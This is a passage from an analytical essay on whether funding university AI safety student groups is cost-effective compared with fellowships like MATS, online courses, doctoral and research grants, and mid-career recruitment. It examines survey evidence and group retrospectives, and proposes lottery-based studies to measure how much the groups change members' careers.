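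Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had wanted to work on AI safety before they applied and had some plan for doing so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had no career plans, and BlueDot estimates that they would not be in the field without the course. On that estimate, each additional career cost about £7,500 (roughly $10,000), less than a tenth of the cost calculated above for MATS.

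The £7,500 estimate could be too low or too high. At one point in its post, BlueDot claims only that most of the 20 would have stayed out of the field. If the right number is 15, the cost rises to £10,000. The 20 also exclude the other 85 people, whom BlueDot believes it helped find suitable jobs sooner. If all of them count, the cost falls to about £1,400. The field was growing quickly between 2022 and 2024, so some people without earlier plans might have entered it anyway. BlueDot had no comparison group, such as the applicants it turned down, so it could not estimate how many.

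BlueDot also doesn't explain what the £440 covers, including whether it covers curriculum design or general overheads. Two employees spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent a further three months on logistics. Those 17 or so weeks of work would account for only a small part of the £150,000 total. The rest may have gone to the people who led the discussions. BlueDot has since automated most of the administration and says that the logistics of a course now take about a fifth of one person's time, so a course of the same size might cost less today.

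A club of 40 that costs $565 per student, including organisers' time, is about as cheap as BlueDot. If BlueDot leads more people into AI safety careers for the same money, the most likely reason is that different people sign up. Someone who applies to an alignment course and describes a career plan is already looking for a way into the field. A club also reaches students who came for the free food and had never considered the subject. Fewer of them will enter the field, but those who do are more likely to have done so because of the club.

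### Doctoral students and professors

Funders can also pay directly for research that begins at once. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the write-up of the Center for AI Safety's model, includes a hypothetical doctoral student who spends five years on trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. The $250,000 grant would yield an estimated 8.7 quality-adjusted research years, or 35 per million dollars, compared with 140 for a top student group and 170 for a highly able scientist.

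In the discussion below the write-up, someone who had worked on the model gave a rough version of the arithmetic for the doctoral student:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5 quality-adjusted research years

The 100 is an ability ten times the average multiplied by a topic ten times as relevant as the model's standard one. The first 0.5 is the student's productivity relative to the peak of a career, and the 0.1 is the model's weight for doctoral students. The 5 is the number of years the student works, and the last 0.5 is a discount for research that comes later. More exact inputs lower the result to 8.7.

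This comparison is unfair to doctoral funding. The model counts a doctoral student's research only until the grant ends, but counts the research of a student group's members for up to sixty years. It also weights a person's work nearly seven times as heavily after the degree as during it, so it leaves out the more valuable years. If a doctoral grant brought someone into AI safety permanently, the figure of 35 per million would be much too low.

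The scientist's figure has the opposite problem, because it assumes that the funder can find someone ten times as able as the average researcher. An average scientist would produce 17 per million, about an eighth of the student group's figure. One reader could find only ability settings of one in the published code and asked where the ten came from. Simon's preference for a few exceptional researchers has the same problem, because a funder who can't identify them in advance will end up overpaying some ordinary ones.

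In the model, the strongest alternative to funding a student group is paying stipends to the same kind of student, undergraduates, to do research on machine learning safety. The stipends produce an estimated 340 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, more than twice the figure for a group. A funder who trusted the estimates could move the money from dinners and retreats to stipends. But the stipends go to students who already have a research opportunity. Somebody has to interest them in the subject and help them find a supervisor first, and a student group can do that.

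All these rankings depend on how urgent research is. The model discounts research by 20 per cent for each year it lies in the future, so work eight years away counts for about 17 per cent of the same work today. The student group ranks first among the model's four student programmes at a much higher discount rate, because of its doctoral students, and ties for last at a very low one. The results depend even more on which topics the modellers think matter, and they say that switching between two plausible views could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

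The money could instead go to established researchers, for whom actual grant sizes are known. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports the first awards from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with money from several governments and AI companies. The average award was £450,000, so Kairos's $9.5 million for student groups would pay for about 16 such projects. These would start sooner than any research a first-year student could do, and a professor can use part of a grant to train doctoral students.

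How much of that research would be additional depends on the terms. Steven, another commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, contrasted a grant for a particular project by a named professor with the endowment of a chair. A funder can judge a project on its merits and compare it with work outside universities. With a chair, he suspected, the university would take the money, let its professors carry on as before, and put the words "AGI safety" in its press releases. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.)

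The essay argues that universities offer the mentoring the field lacks, and that peer review forces people to produce concrete results. One participant agreed that doctoral students probably get better mentoring in a university than in a nonprofit or on their own, but expected most of them to work on irrelevant problems. Simon thought academics had too much incentive to choose questions they could answer quickly and publish. A funder can partly address both complaints by choosing which project to fund, which is easier than determining what a student group member will be doing in ten years.

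### Mid-career professionals

An experienced engineer or civil servant doesn't have to finish a degree first and may already know how to run a team or draft a regulation. If the field needs people soon, this should make mid-career recruits better value than students. There is very little published evidence on what they cost. Kairos plans residential workshops for mid-career people and says short workshops are the best way it knows to get people already familiar with AI safety to work on it full-time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, for about 30 people each, but hasn't published a cost per participant or the number who changed jobs.

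Fellowships already take some career changers. In the winter 2023–24 cohort at MATS, only 48 per cent of scholars were studying for a degree, though many of the others may have been recent graduates. An adviser at Successif, which helps people move into AI safety careers, commented on Clay's post that her clients often ask how well fellowships work as a way into the field. Neither she nor Clay could give a success rate for people with ten years' experience.

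Mid-career people also give up more to move into AI safety. A stipend of $5,000 a month, the rate at MATS in autumn 2026, is attractive to a graduate student but a large pay cut for a senior software engineer. A funder who wants many such engineers may have to pay them closer to their current salaries, or find people with savings and strong convictions. Student groups avoid this cost because they reach people before they earn high salaries.

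### How many careers a group has to produce

A funder can turn these comparisons into a target. Divide what a group costs in a year by the price of an additional career elsewhere, and the result is the number of additional careers the group has to produce each year to do as well as the alternative:

careers needed per year = (grant + unpaid hours × value of an hour) ÷ cost of an additional career elsewhere

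If all of Kairos's $9.5 million counts as spending on 100 groups, it has $47,500 a year for each. If the best alternative produces one additional career for every $100,000, which is close to the rough estimate for MATS, a group has to produce 0.475 additional careers a year to match that, or about one every two years.

The group's full cost also includes the organisers' time. If four students each give eight hours a week for thirty weeks, they contribute 960 unpaid hours, worth $24,000 at $25 an hour, a rate within the range that Open Philanthropy used to pay undergraduates. This raises the full cost to $71,500 and the target to about 0.7 additional careers a year, or two every three years. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

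| Cost of one additional career elsewhere | Careers needed per year, counting only the grant | Careers needed per year, counting organisers' time too |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| $50,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $200,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first row uses the price from BlueDot's 2022 course. If a funder could keep buying additional careers for $10,000 each, hardly any student group could match that price, and neither could MATS. But the price leaves out participants' time. If each of BlueDot's 342 students spent 20 hours on the course and an hour is worth $25, their time comes to $171,000, which nearly doubles the cost of each career. Counting members' time the same way adds $20,000 a year to the cost of a club with 40 members and raises its target in the $100,000 row to about 0.9.

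The value of organisers' hours matters even more. Twenty-five dollars an hour is a reasonable wage for an undergraduate, but the field might lose much more than that if the organiser would otherwise have become a strong researcher a year earlier. At $100 an hour, 960 hours are worth $96,000, and the group has to produce 1.4 additional careers a year to break even. For a small club with a $10,000 grant and the same four organisers, the students' time is about 70 per cent of the full cost even at $25 an hour. Such a club needs one additional career every three years to break even, although a grantmaker who counted only the grant would put it at one every ten.

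The target counts every additional career equally, which overstates the value of groups if MATS fellows start research sooner or do it better. A group may also produce things that the calculation leaves out, such as friendships that keep people in the field, or a lawyer who takes AI risk seriously. It is uncertain whether an ordinary group produces 0.7 additional careers a year. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in any of its programmes, but it hasn't published a separate figure for student groups.

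### Groups as a source of applicants

Supporters can reply that a fellowship like MATS needs applicants who already know and care about AI safety, so student groups don't really compete with it. If the groups supply some of the best applicants, they deserve part of the credit for the fellowship's success, and closing them to pay for more fellowships would make the fellowships worse.

MATS is not short of applicants overall. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications, sent about 600 people in its main research track through to the final stage, and made about 120 offers. If a student group had produced one more successful applicant, the cohort would have been the same size, and somebody else would have lost a place. The group's contribution would have been the difference between its member and the person displaced.

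Suppose a group of clubs costs $1 million a year and supplies 30 fellows to a programme that fills all its places. Without the clubs, the programme would give those 30 places to the next people on its list.

- If the replacements would be 90 per cent as valuable, the clubs add the equivalent of three fellows, at $333,000 each.
- If the replacements would be half as valuable, the clubs add the equivalent of fifteen, at $67,000 each.
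- If there were no suitable replacements and the places stayed empty, the clubs would add all thirty, at $33,000 each.

The clubs spend the same money and send the same people in all three cases. Thirty members enter the fellowship each time, and both the clubs and the fellowship would count them as successes. Dividing each programme's budget by its successes gives its average cost per success, but these averages don't show what would happen if a funder moved the next $100,000 from one programme to the other.

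An extra $100,000 helps a fellowship a lot when good applicants and good mentors are waiting and only money is missing. In 2024 MATS was in that position and could add people for about $24,000 each. Once a fellowship has taken on all the good mentors, more money pays for places under worse mentors or for weaker applicants. MATS warns that poor selection of scholars wastes mentors' time as well as grants. At that point the money might do more for a programme that improves the next year's applicants.

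The next dollar for student groups may also buy less than the average one. The first few hundred dollars let a founder hold meetings, while a later $20,000 may pay for a second retreat for the same people. And an organisation that distributes much more money has to find good uses for it quickly. One reader commented on Kairos's announcement of its $50 million grant, warning that the organisation was taking on too many new directions at once and probably overestimated how clearly it could define success in each.

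Existing data don't show how much fellowships rely on student groups. Only 12.4 per cent of the people in Clay's dataset had done another AI safety fellowship first, and among those from MATS the figure was 15.1 per cent. He took this to mean that most fellows come from outside the standard route. But his dataset records fellowships, not student group membership, so a fellow with no earlier fellowship might have spent two years in a group. People are also less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn than a famous one.

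The number of applicants is now rising without much help from groups. Many applicants to Kairos's programmes said that recent news about AI had prompted their interest. Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weak and that the number of strong ones rose more slowly. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year and will need more strong applicants to maintain its standard. A group does very little for the field by adding another average applicant, but one that turns a good applicant into an excellent one may be worth more now than in 2022, because there are more places for such people to go.

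## Whether groups change careers

An average student group would have to produce roughly 0.7 additional careers a year to match a fellowship like MATS. An additional career is one that would not have happened, or would have begun later, without the group. Groups and their funders mostly publish placements instead, which are members' entries into paid fellowships or jobs. An organiser can count placements by asking former members what they do now, but counting additional careers requires working out what those people would have done without the group, which nobody can observe.

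Suppose ten members of a group take jobs in AI safety. Without the group, five would have taken the same jobs at the same time, two would have taken them a year later, and three would have become software engineers elsewhere. If each career lasts ten years, the ten members will do 100 years of work in AI safety. The group is responsible for 32 of those years, 30 from the three who would have become engineers and two from the two who started a year earlier.

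### How placements mislead

Students who join a group tend to be interested in AI safety already, so a group can look very effective without changing anyone's career. Suppose 20 students at a university are set on working in AI safety, and half of them will manage it whether or not there is a group. All 20 join the group, along with 80 others who are merely curious. Some years later, ten former members work in the field and hardly anyone else from the university does, but those ten would have done so without the group.

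Several programmes can also take credit for the same person's career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts from nine people of how they got their present jobs. One of them, Adam Kaufman, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group. He met the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. He thinks that the people around him at Harvard were probably necessary for him to consider the career seriously, that the conversation at the retreat probably led to his job, and that he could not have got it without the MATS internship. If he is right, the organisers of the group, the retreat and the internship can each truthfully report one additional career, and a funder who adds up their reports will count his career three times.

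Surveys of former members tend to miss people who have lost touch with the group. Fewer than half of the alumni contacted for utilistrutil's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) replied to its survey, and a student club will usually get a lower response rate, because its members lose their university email addresses when they graduate and the organisers who knew them graduate too. This can also hide successes, since a student who came to three meetings and took a job in AI safety four years later will probably not appear in anyone's records.

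Some people would have entered the field without a group but start sooner because of it. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having people at Oxford who thought about AI safety perhaps made her take it seriously six months sooner. Julian Hazell, a colleague, said that a career grant and GovAI's fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have entered AI governance anyway. Twenty people who each start six months early add as much work as one ten-year career that would not otherwise have happened. Brewer added that taking the subject seriously led to a summer fellowship, and a small head start can sometimes decide whether a person gets a place at all.

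A group can even change a member's career without increasing the number of people working in the field. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference, like a referral from a student group, may only move one good applicant ahead of another.

### The 2020 survey

Supporters of student groups often cite two surveys by Open Philanthropy. The first, in late 2020, covered people it considered promising, and no question had more than 217 respondents. The respondents were unusual even among effective altruists. Of these, 44 per cent had taken their first degree at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15 per cent of respondents to a much larger 2019 survey of effective altruists (Rose, 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*).

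The survey asked about 34 organisations, writers, groups and discussion platforms connected with effective altruism. Rose found that organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit for respondents' expected impact, while books, blogs and other content received 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and discussion platforms together received 10 to 20 per cent. University groups received between two thirds and three quarters of the credit given to groups, so their share of the total was at most about 15 per cent, and less once discussion platforms are excluded. Another measure also let respondents credit particular people they had talked to. On that measure, groups and platforms received about 10 per cent and individual people 30 per cent. Some respondents presumably met those people through a group, in which case the 10 per cent is too low.

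The same survey contains a result that seems much more favourable to groups. When respondents wrote down the few things that had affected them most, without a list to choose from, they named effective altruism groups far more often than any other item Rose counted. The two results can both be true because Rose counted all 66 groups that respondents mentioned as one item, but counted each organisation and each writer separately. The organisations together still got several times as much credit as the groups.

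Rose acknowledges that the survey mostly covers success stories and includes very few people who started towards this kind of work and then turned away. Most of the influences it records date from 2015 to 2018, before there were many AI safety groups, and nearly all the groups in it were effective altruism groups.

Even a well-designed survey of people who entered the field can't show whether student groups affected who entered, because it leaves out those who didn't. Suppose a quarter of the respondents had belonged to a group. If a quarter of equally able and interested people who never entered the field had also belonged to one, membership made no difference to who entered. If only 5 per cent had, groups probably do something, or at least attract people with some quality that the comparison has missed.

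### The 2023 survey

In their 2026 appeal for potential founders, Chin and Rodskog wrote that university groups were the most common career influence in a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. This was Open Philanthropy's second survey, and Bergal published some of its results in the same essay as the nine accounts.

Their description matches her table. The survey asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. These were the most common:

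| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (a careers advice organisation) | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Other or unspecified groups | 22 | 7% |

University groups were the most common answer, but three quarters of respondents did not put one among their top four. The ranking also depends on how Bergal's team sorted the answers, which she calls somewhat subjective. As in 2020, university groups share one row, while writers have a row each. Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander have 101 mentions between them. Some respondents will have named more than one of the six, so fewer than 101 people listed at least one, but the number could well be higher than 82. Reading might have come first if books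 and blogs had shared a single row.

Bergal acknowledges several limitations. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have reminded them of the programmes it funds. The answers mainly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when many more of those now doing useful work entered the field through effective altruism than through AI safety directly. Bergal also has an interest in the answer, since her team pays for student groups and she wrote the essay to persuade more people to take up field-building.

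Still, a quarter is a lot, given that the answers were unprompted and people could have named a parent, a professor or a book. This is good evidence that many people in the field feel they owe something to a student group. It doesn't show how many of the 82 would be doing something else today without one, or how many of the groups were about AI.

### Accounts from Harvard

The best evidence that groups lead to additional careers may come from the few people who have described in detail what a group did for them. Kaufman, Gabriel Wu and Max Nadeau, three of Bergal's nine, were students at Harvard. Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived as a first-year student, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly to talk about such threats. Organisers of the later AI safety group picked him out and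 kept reminding him to apply for things. He thinks this made him a lot more likely to attend a research bootcamp, which led to other opportunities. Nadeau, who now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, had believed since school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone worked on making it safe until he met people at Harvard who did.

All three were worried about AI, or about catastrophes in general, before a group helped them, so they were self-selected. But interest alone had not been enough. Each describes something specific that was missing and that other students supplied: friends who took the problem seriously, a push to apply, or the knowledge that the field existed. Kaufman said that without the club he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

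Bergal says she cherry-picked these accounts to some extent, and people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise. In a field this small, someone like Nadeau might have found out within a year or two anyway that others were working on the problem. The accounts are enough to show that a group can make the difference for a student who is already interested, but not how often this happens.

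### Kairos's count of 80

Kairos has looked for results more systematically than most. It had an AI agent search for which of all its past programme participants now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each result by hand. Staff kept only people at organisations that Kairos considers properly committed to AI safety or AI policy, which left about 80. Unlike most figures of this kind, this count excludes fellowships. It also does not depend on who chose to answer a survey.

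Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and in one respect it probably is. The staff could remove people the agent had wrongly included but had no easy way to find those it had missed. Someone with a common name or no public profile could easily be missed.

Some of the 80 might have entered AI safety without Kairos. Kairos says it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of them. It argues that its programmes reach people early and that many of the 80 had taken part in no other organisation's programmes, and it cites its surveys of participants before and after. It has not published the survey results or said how large the fraction is. A person with no other programme on record may also have already been reading about AI safety alone for years.

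Kairos also has not said how many people it searched for. SPAR alone had 309 mentees in one round in autumn 2025, so the 80 came from at least several hundred people and probably many more.

None of these figures is a count of student group members who found jobs. SPAR accepts applicants who have never belonged to a student group, and any of them who found a job would be among the 80. Pathfinder admits only group organisers, so an ordinary member who took a group's introductory course and went straight to a job would be missing from the 80 unless they had also done another Kairos programme. Kairos could get much closer to the right figure by asking each of the 80 whether they had belonged to a student group before they applied.

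### Georgia Tech's year

*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, is the fullest public record of a single group's year. The group offered technical and policy versions of its introductory fellowship in both semesters, received 359 applications and made about 169 offers.

| Course | Applications | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
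| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Only about 70 of those admitted were undergraduates. Another 52 were master's students, 20 were doctoral students, and 27 were not students. By the end, technical discussion groups had shrunk to about half their starting size and policy groups to 85 per cent of theirs. Many people stopped coming or doing the readings, while others were extremely engaged.

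The group says that more than 15 members have gone into paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous report. Dividing 15 by the 169 people it admitted to a course that year would not give the share who go on to a placement, because the 15 are group members, some of whom may have taken the course in an earlier year or never taken it. People admitted in spring 2026 had barely had time to finish the course and apply for anything by July. Anyone who took both courses would also count twice among the 169.

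The result also changes with the choice of denominator:

| Compared with | Number | Fifteen placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 359 | 4% |
| Admissions | about 169 | 9% |
| People still attending at the end | about 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15–30% |

A group that wanted to look effective could truthfully cite the last row. None of the rows shows the group's effect on careers. The figure of 15 also combines fellowships with jobs, and the group doesn't say how many there were of each. Its list of destinations includes MATS, the Georgia House of Representatives and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, but also many places on SPAR, which is part-time.

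The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports that almost every member who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety for the long term, "expressed interest in AI safety early on". This is more informative than the ratio. The group uses it to advise others to spend their organisers' time on a few highly motivated people. It also suggests that the group mostly helps students who are already inclined towards the field, and seldom turns an indifferent one into a researcher. The Harvard accounts are consistent with this, and BlueDot found the same among people who took its online course. If so, the group's effect on each of the 15 depends on how far they would have got without help, and many would have reached the same point later.

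The remark is limited evidence, though. "Early on" could mean before joining or in the first few weeks of membership, and in the second case the course itself may have produced the interest. Organisers also act on the pattern they have noticed by giving promising members one-to-one conversations, referring them to programmes and sending them to workshops. If keen members get most of the help, they will have most of the successes, even if the same help would have worked on others.

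The group's three main success stories all depended on conversations. One student had dinner with an organiser and became an organiser within about a week. He went on to the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Organisers also met Glenn Matlin, the doctoral student who recruits undergraduates from the group, to hear about his research. They kept talking, and he is now in the extension phase of MATS and starting an organisation. The third person got involved through a friendship with one organiser and a conversation over pizza with another. Chief of staff is a generalist job, so running the group plausibly helped the first student get it. Matlin already had a research career, so the group more likely redirected that career than started it.

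Suppose the group's ten board members each give eight hours a week for thirty weeks, valued at $25 an hour, and its grant is $47,500, the average if Kairos split its budget evenly among 100 groups. The year then costs $107,500. If an additional career costs $100,000 elsewhere, the group has to produce 1.1 of them to be worth its cost. If half of the 15 placements lead to lasting jobs, about one in seven of those has to be a career that would not have happened otherwise. That seems quite achievable, even with a lot of self-selection. But if the group only brought seven or eight careers forward by six months, it added less than four years of work, which is well short of 1.1 careers.

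The group describes 2025–26 as an outlier year, so the calculation is weak evidence about the average club. Groups are also more likely to publish a retrospective after a good year, and a group that dissolved after its founder graduated has nobody left to write one.

### What groups say about their failures

Georgia Tech's organisers are unusually open about what didn't work. In spring 2025 the group began study cohorts for members who wanted to learn the engineering skills that research requires. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group's account of that year, was cautious but hopeful, reporting that eight people had joined and that most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers after graduation. A year later, about 40 people had taken part, two of them still worked with the group, and the organisers closed the programme. Some of the others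 may be doing AI safety work elsewhere, but the programme's record is still a reason not to treat a student's plans in the first few weeks as an outcome.

The group also tried to get people who had finished the course to start research without joining its team. Organisers had them read SPAR's project list, choose a few mentors, propose ideas and spend a week or two on a small piece of research, and offered to help them contact mentors elsewhere. Nobody pursued a project independently. The organisers wonder whether this is a problem, because people who contribute to the field will have to act on their own initiative at some point. They may be right, but then the course is partly selecting people who would act anyway, so it adds fewer careers to the field than the number of people it places.

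The Harvard and MIT groups reported a similar pattern of attendance in late 2022. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment had over 230 applicants for a joint introductory course, enrolled about 130, and had about 60 still attending when they wrote. Their two much smaller governance courses kept 14 of 15 participants. Georgia Tech's policy course also kept a much larger share of its participants than its technical one, which may mean that technical readings put beginners off or that policy students are more committed when they apply. Attrition was especially high at MIT, where the organisers blamed a late start, the lack of an office and fewer groups of friends taking part together, among other things. They also noticed that participants' favourite material, on recent research into how AI models work internally, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left.

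This involved far more labour than most groups have. Over a dozen organisers gave more than ten hours a week, and several worked on the groups nearly full-time.

As evidence of career effects, the two groups reported what participants said they intended to do. Their two retreats drew 85 people, and several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field afterwards. Earlier in 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team, then three months old, reported more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. By March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, it had 35 Harvard and MIT students and about 50 more in its fellowship. In 2024 the group, by then called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), announced that members had released over 24 papers and governance works since June. None of these figures shows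 how many members went on to careers in AI safety. The students who were members in 2022 have now had time to graduate and find jobs, so an organiser with the old membership list could count them in a few days.

### An attempt to grade the effect

The Centre for Effective Altruism's review of the year (CEA, 2020) describes a survey of 145 members of groups that had received ten of its major grants in 2019. CEA staff judged that 86 of these members had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. They then graded how much they thought the group had changed what each of the 86 did, and rated its influence as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three.

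On these figures, 59 per cent of those surveyed had done something significant, but the group had a strong effect on only 2 per cent and a moderate or strong effect on 15 per cent. Counting every significant action as the group's achievement would give nearly thirty times as many successes as counting only the strong effects.

The grades are debatable. The Centre's example of a strong case is a technical researcher with internship offers from top companies, who attended more than 20 events and thought contact with the movement had made the career more likely. Its example of a weak case is a person at an organisation close to effective altruism who would not have considered the job without the group. Judged only by what the group changed, the second case is at least as strong as the first. The staff seem to have been influenced by how valuable they thought the work was. They were also grading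 groups that the Centre had paid for, and fewer people had answered the survey than they expected.

These were effective altruism groups before the pandemic, and the grants paid for organisers' salaries, so the percentages do not apply to an AI safety club in 2026. An AI safety group could still use the same method. It could give two outsiders an anonymous description of each placement, ask them separately to estimate the chance that the person would have entered the field anyway, and publish both estimates. Any disagreement would at least show readers how uncertain the estimates were.

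### Following applicants on both sides of an admission line

A better estimate would compare people who took the course with similar people who did not. Groups that reject applicants already have such a comparison group. AISST's Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship drew more than a hundred applicants each semester in its early years and accepted around half, and Georgia Tech's group rejected 164 applications in autumn 2025.

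Organisers would score every applicant, admit those above a fixed line, and find out three years later what all the applicants were doing, including those they had rejected. Applicants just above and just below the line should be nearly identical on average, except that only those above it were offered a place. If far more of those just above it work in AI safety, the course probably made the difference. Georgia Tech's organisers call their selection noisy and believe they lost several great applicants in the autumn. Although this is bad for the group, noisy selection helps a study because it means luck had a lot to do with who got in.

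A lottery would be better still. Organisers could admit the clearly excellent, reject the clearly unsuitable and draw lots for everyone in between. The number of people needed in each half of the lottery is approximately:

people per half = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the share of people who would take an AI safety job without the offer of a place, and q is the share who would with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one if there is none. If the course raises the share from 5 to 10 per cent, each half needs about 430 people. A strict admission cutoff requires more, because the people above it also have better scores, and the analysis has to separate the effect of the offer from that of the score. If scores follow a bell curve and groups admit the top half, a cutoff requires about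 2.75 times as many people.

| Share in AI safety jobs without the offer | Share with the offer | Total people, lottery | Total people, admission line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4,600 | 12,700 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,170 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 10% | 860 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 15% | 275 | 760 |

No single club could run a lottery this large. Ten groups that each drew lots for 20 borderline applicants a semester would need about four and a half semesters to reach 860 people, and would then have to wait for them to finish their degrees. If half of those admitted drop out of the course and it helps only those who finish, a five-point benefit shrinks to two and a half points across everyone admitted, and the lottery needs about 2,900 people instead of 860.

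Tracking rejected applicants would take fairly little work, because Kairos's method of automated searches and manual checks works equally well for them. Kairos also hopes that its new database of candidates will one day help track what field-building programmes achieve. Participants can opt out, so a study would still need to search for those who did.

Supporters of student groups have a good objection to this design. They believe a few exceptional members account for most of the value, and no organiser would enter an obviously exceptional applicant in a lottery. The study would therefore measure the course's effect on borderline applicants, who may matter least. Rejected applicants could also still come to talks and make friends with organisers, so the study would miss those effects of the group, and some would take an online course instead. A finding of no effect would be a reason to stop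 enlarging introductory courses, but not to close the groups.

### Starting new groups in random order

Delaying support for some new groups would test the effect of having a group at all. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative is well placed to do this. Chin says limited capacity is one reason it began with the United States, and if it can't approach every university on its list at once, it could choose the order at random and lose very little. Researchers would then compare how many students entered AI safety jobs over the next few years from the universities it approached first and from those still waiting.

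Suppose a university without a group sends one student into an AI safety job every two years, and a group adds 0.7 a year. Over two years, universities with groups would average 2.4 and the others 1. If the counts varied only by chance, 28 universities would be enough to detect the difference. But the Initiative won't find a founder everywhere. If it succeeds at half the universities it approaches, their average falls to 1.7 and the study needs about 88 universities, more than the 63 in the American top 100 that lack a group. The study would need still more because large technical universities send many more people into the field than small colleges do, though pairing similar universities before randomly choosing which to approach would offset some of this increase.

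So the Initiative would probably have to include universities abroad, where Chin says it is already preparing to work, or follow students for at least four years. A longer study would also give new groups time to become effective. But the universities that wait would get no help from the Initiative during the study, and some students there would start groups anyway, which would make the difference between the two sets of universities harder to detect. It is too late to randomise the groups due to start this autumn, but the Initiative could still draw lots among the universities it has not yet approached.

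## The quality of student research

The number of people who enter AI safety doesn't show whether they do good research. A student's first project gives some early evidence, but its purpose may be to train the student rather than to advance the field. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023) said it started its research programme both because students might contribute something to the field and because they would gain experience and find out whether research suited them.

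A project meant to produce a useful result succeeds if other researchers use it, for example by building on the method, running the same test on newer models, or dropping an idea that the project showed to be wrong. If the project is meant to train a student, it succeeds if she gains a new skill, such as choosing a good question, designing a sound experiment or spotting a mistake in her own results, and she can learn all of these from an idea that fails. One supervisor in the Berkeley programme, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic, gave his students open-source software projects to build their engineering skills. Such work could be excellent training even if it never leads to a paper.

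The two purposes also call for different supervision. A supervisor who mainly wants the result will give students narrow tasks and take over when they get stuck. One who mainly wants to train them will sometimes let them pursue a bad approach until they see what is wrong with it. Programmes usually claim both benefits for the same project, which makes it hard to say that any project has failed.

### The objection to student projects

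Sceptics argue that beginners without expert supervision produce weak work, take up mentors' time and learn to pick topics that are easy to publish. Some evidence for this comes from academics who study how computers handle human language. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they are frustrated with the many trainees now entering mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. They complain that these trainees pay little attention to mainstream academic work and so "reinvent" existing methods.

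The same article suggests why so many beginners choose this topic. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students had pushed some language researchers towards it, since students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Participants in the Harvard and MIT course also liked this material best. Students who choose a topic because it is popular can find that interest in it fades, and Google DeepMind has already pulled back from some of its work in the area. But the complaints concern trainees in general, and nobody quoted in the article says how many student projects repeat old work.

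A student project adds to the field's output only if it achieves more than the mentor would have achieved alone in the same time. SPAR asks mentors for two to ten hours a week and students for five to twenty. If four students each work ten hours and their mentor gives five, the students put in eight hours for each of the mentor's, so the project adds to output if a student's hour achieves more than an eighth of what the mentor's would. If two students each work five hours and their mentor gives ten, a student's hour would have to achieve more than the mentor's, which is unlikely for a beginner. Small teams that need a lot of help are therefore hard to defend except as training.

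### What happened at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's organisers have tried several ways of moving people from the introductory fellowship into research. Most people who finish the course aren't yet good enough for a fellowship like MATS, and few professors at the university work on AI safety, so these students have no obvious next step.

The organisers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative first tried to supply that step themselves by suggesting project ideas, sorting people into teams and mentoring them. They expect a publishable outcome from two of the six projects, and both took far longer than they wanted. Participants and organisers both reported lacking time. The organisers also think they ended up with the wrong people, because it was easy to agree to a project at the start and do very little later.

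Six projects are too few to establish a success rate. If every project had the same chance of producing something publishable, two successes out of six would be compatible with a chance from about 4 to 78 per cent. The reasons for the delays are more informative than the ratio. A student with four other courses will put off an ungraded, unpaid project, and a student organiser has no authority to insist.

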